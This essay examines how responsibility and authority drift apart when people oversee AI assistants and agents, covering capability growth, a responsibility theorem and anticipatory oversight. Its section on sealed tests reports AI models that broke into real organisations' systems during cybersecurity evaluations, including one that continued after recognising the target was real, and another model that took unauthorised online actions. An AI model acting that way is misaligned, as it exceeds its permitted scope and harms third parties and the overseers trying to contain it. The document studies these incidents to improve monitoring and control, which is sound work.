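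Busy people also change the rules informally. Suppose a senior lawyer tells the paralegals not to check suggestions that the assistant marks as low-risk. The function allocation table still requires a paralegal to approve every clause, but the assistant now decides the low-risk ones, and the paralegals are still responsible for them. An auditor who read only the written procedures would miss this mismatch. Some informal practices repair a bad design, as the covert work system at the nuclear plant Hirschhorn described partly did, so a company should find out what a practice is for before banning it.

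Then the firm wins a client whose contracts follow another country's law. The assistant makes more mistakes, and the paralegals are worse at spotting them because they don't know that law either. Unfamiliar conditions often reduce the abilities of both the human and the machine at once, and a trial before deployment can cover only some of those conditions. HAVEit's car withdrew a driving mode when its sensors degraded. The contract assistant would need a similar safeguard, such as refusing contracts under laws that nobody had tested it on.

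Finally, the supplier updates the software. The new version may make mistakes that the paralegals haven't learned to look for. Even an update that only removes errors can create a mismatch, because monitoring is harder when errors are rarer.

### When the machine's ability doubles in months

Updates matter most for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, because their abilities change quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length is the time a skilled person would need, and AI "can complete" a task if it succeeds half the time. At that rate, the tasks become about three times as long in six months and ten times as long in a year.

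A more able machine can create mismatches in three ways, even though it might seem to make a design safer because the inequalities limit authority.

As agents take on longer tasks, their work takes longer to review. If checking a piece of work takes a sixth of the time a person would need to do it, a one-hour task needs ten minutes of review. The best public models can now handle tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours, which would need four and a half hours of review. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person would, so the company is under pressure to shorten the review.

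Control also shifts from the person to the agent when the agent works through longer tasks between approvals. The agent then makes more of the decisions, but the person who approves the result remains responsible for all of it.

The third way a mismatch can appear is through an update that lets an agent do something the team never forbade because the agent couldn't do it before. The agent then already has permission to do it. A team should therefore not rely on an agent's current limits when listing what it may do.

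Measurements of an agent's ability are too rough to settle how much authority it should have. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the current doubling rate, that interval spans about a year of progress. METR also warns that the time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work independently.

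Success rates also differ between tasks, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In a breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A manager who relied on the average would give agents too much authority over writing that code.

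In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than benchmarks suggest. A design team should therefore measure the agent on the tasks it will do and record the date. But even OpenAI's internal success rate doubled in seven months, so these measurements soon go out of date.

### A sealed test with an open connection

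In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In these tests, a model had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network, and breaking in was part of the assignment. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew. In six test runs, models entered the real systems of three organisations, which they at first took for part of the exercise. Anthropic had managed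 to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The design was consistent on paper. The model could attack whatever it found, and the network was supposed to ensure that it found only fictional machines. The instructions didn't limit where the model could look, so nothing else restricted it when the network isolation failed. A reviewer who read the design could have asked what would happen if the isolation failed, and recommended a second barrier. But no document could have shown that the isolation had already failed, so someone had to test the connection from inside the environment to find out.

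Anthropic was responsible for containing the models and had the authority to stop them, which it used on the day its reviewers found the first suspicious records. But it lacked information, because nobody was monitoring the logs in real time. The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, so Anthropic had responsibility without ability for months.

The models did not reliably make up for the error. One recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Another suspected it was on the real internet, then concluded it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped when it realised its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

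The same wiring mistake would have mattered less with a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges that a test with only fictional targets may look low-risk, and that the company must change how it assesses such threats as agents become more capable.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a different case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The testers had deliberately given a model internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. The mismatch was between what the model could reach and what it was allowed to do there. Testing the connection would not have revealed this, because the testers intended the model to have that access.

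### A theorem about shared accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that when AI agents are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility can be legitimate. They consider a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. The shares have to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affect the outcome can have a share.
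- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents affect each other. In one example, an AI program makes a diagnosis, another recommends a treatment, and a physician reviews the recommendation and sends updates back to the first program. An agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If Λ is the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in such loops, and n is the number of members in the smallest loop, the four axioms conflict whenever

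Λ > 1 − 1/n

The proof has three steps. First, each loop produces some type of outcome that nobody outside the loop affects, so only its n members can share responsibility for that outcome. Second, autonomous agents are hard to predict, and Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Third, completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, which is impossible if n(1 − Λ) is less than 1.

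For example, the smallest loop in their model of a trading firm has three members, and Λ is 0.621. Together the members can carry up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which covers the total responsibility of 1. If Λ rises to 0.7, they can carry only 0.9, and nobody holds the remaining 10%. Adding an audit board would not help, because the agents would be just as hard to predict.

### Whether the axioms fit real organisations

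The second step of the proof does not hold in general. Suppose the loop can end only with a trade going ahead or not going ahead. If nobody outside the loop affects the first outcome, nobody outside affects the second either, so the limit applies to both. With Λ at 0.7, each member would have to give each outcome a probability of at most 30%, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. The step fails because people can predict a common outcome without understanding how the agents reach it. The formula is therefore not a safe way to decide which systems can be governed.

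The foreseeability axiom also causes problems in cases without AI. Suppose three engineers take a shortcut that each knows has a 1% chance of causing an explosion, and the plant explodes. Under the axiom, each can have at most 1% of the responsibility, which leaves 97% unassigned. Most people would ask whether the engineers should have guarded against the explosion. Below their threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result only by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1. They tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this checks the model's internal consistency, not its fit to real systems.

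Completeness, the requirement that shares of responsibility add up to 1, suits some institutions, such as the jury that divided the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*. But under joint and several liability, a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as evidence that the law rejects partial allocation, but it also shows that responsibility need not be divided into such shares.

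The first step of the proof applies least well to organisations, because it assumes that the loop is already built. A manager who chose the agents or decided how many people would supervise them therefore counts as having no effect on the outcome. Uber's managers, who were outside the car, decided that only one person would be in it. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes to its test environment as if it alone were responsible, although nobody there had foreseen the intrusions.

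Under the theorem, machines can also carry responsibility. In the medical example, Λ is 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667 for a loop of three. But under the same limit, the physician can carry at most 82.5% of the responsibility. If only people can be responsible, the other 17.5% has to go to someone outside the loop, whom the theorem excludes.

If people can be responsible only for what they could foresee when they acted, some outcomes will have no fully responsible party. One possible solution is to consider what people could have done earlier.

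### Arranging oversight in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. In the paper's example, the head of a research group uses an AI agent to handle her correspondence. The agent deals with dozens of items an hour, so approving each one would defeat the purpose of using it. Instead, she specifies in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, what it should take into account and when it must refer back to her. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and revises the instructions.

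She has to look for patterns as well as single mistakes. The agent might decline many meetings in a week, each for a good reason, and turn out to have declined mostly students, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would not see this by reading any one refusal.

Baum and colleagues argue that people exercise responsibility by arranging oversight in this way. People have duties to guard against certain harms because of their roles, as a surgeon or a driver does. The research leader's instructions reflect her duties to supervise students and keep unpublished work confidential. Someone who delegates work to an agent fulfils her duty to guard against harm by writing, checking and revising such instructions well, or by not using an agent she cannot properly oversee.

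If the agent still causes harm of a kind that her role required her to guard against, she owes the people affected an explanation, even if she did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. She is answerable even if she couldn't have foreseen the particular harm, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. She is to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

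The account therefore rejects two of the theorem's axioms. A person can be answerable for more than she could foresee, and answerability isn't divided among the parties. If the software failed to follow her instructions, both she and its provider can be fully answerable.

This fits the consistency principle better than the theorem does, because it places the relevant ability at the time when people can still use it, as with the drunk driver. But the research leader may not have had that ability either. Her employer may dictate some of the instructions, and she may lack the time to inspect the results. At 30 items an hour, the agent handles 240 in an eight-hour day, and spending one minute on each would take her four hours. Baum and colleagues acknowledge both constraints, and the danger that instructions and inspection records become a ritual that only looks like oversight. They conclude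 that organisations should defer using current systems if those systems can't support this kind of oversight where it is needed.

Explanation and blame may also be harder to separate in practice than in philosophy. In the experiment by Beckers and colleagues, doubts about a driver's ability did not reduce the blame. Someone who always has to explain may well end up being blamed. The account also covers only one person overseeing one or more agents, and leaves cases with several overseers, or an institution as overseer, to later work.

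### Keeping the check up to date

A team can extend a design-time check into operation by writing down the assumptions behind it. Each assumption needs a date, the evidence for it, a sign that would show it has failed, and a named person who can act on that sign. If that person can't stop or change the system, the team has created another case of responsibility without authority. The team also needs to review the information it collects. Uber, for example, recorded videos of its operators but rarely checked them.

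The table gives examples for the contract assistant and for a sealed test environment.

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegals can judge a clause without the assistant | Scores drop in a regular exercise done by hand | Provide practice or move the responsibility |
| Each clause gets three minutes | Average time per clause falls | Add staff or accept less work |
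| Paralegals read every suggestion | Many approvals take only seconds | Find out why before changing the rule |
| Contracts follow the laws used in testing | A contract names another country's law | Send it to a specialist |
| The software is the version the firm tested | The version number changes | Repeat the checks that depend on it |
| The test machine has no internet access | An attempt to connect succeeds | Stop the test |

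Machines can check some assumptions continuously, as the redesigned MCAS does by comparing its two sensors. Checking people takes longer because a few results are weak evidence. Suppose the firm requires paralegals to catch 95% of serious errors, plants 20 errors a month, and investigates if they miss three or more. If their true rate falls to 85%, the firm has about a 60% chance of noticing in the first month and an 84% chance within two. If the rate stays at 95%, it will investigate needlessly in about one month out of 13. Planting more errors would make the test more reliable but take more of the paralegals' time.

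After an update, the team can use the list to decide which checks to repeat. A new version of the assistant, for example, requires a new test with planted errors but not a new review of who may approve a contract. Skill loss and informal practice can develop without an update, so the team also needs to repeat the checks on fixed dates. Annual reviews would be too infrequent for an AI agent improving at the rate METR measured, because the agent could be completing tasks ten times as long by the next review.

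Checking an assumption against operating data can reveal incidents, as Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs shows. Anthropic had assumed that the test machines had no internet access. The search found the three incidents but missed a set of records from other tests that also had access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered the omission in August, while assembling records for an outside review by METR. The missed records contained a fourth incident, from January.

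The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The search worked, but it began only after another company's disclosure and months after the first intrusion. Routine spot checks would probably not have helped much, because only six of the 141,006 runs in the first search involved an intrusion. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing an intrusion. Testing the connection could have exposed the false assumption before any model acted on it. Anthropic lists careful validation of every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.
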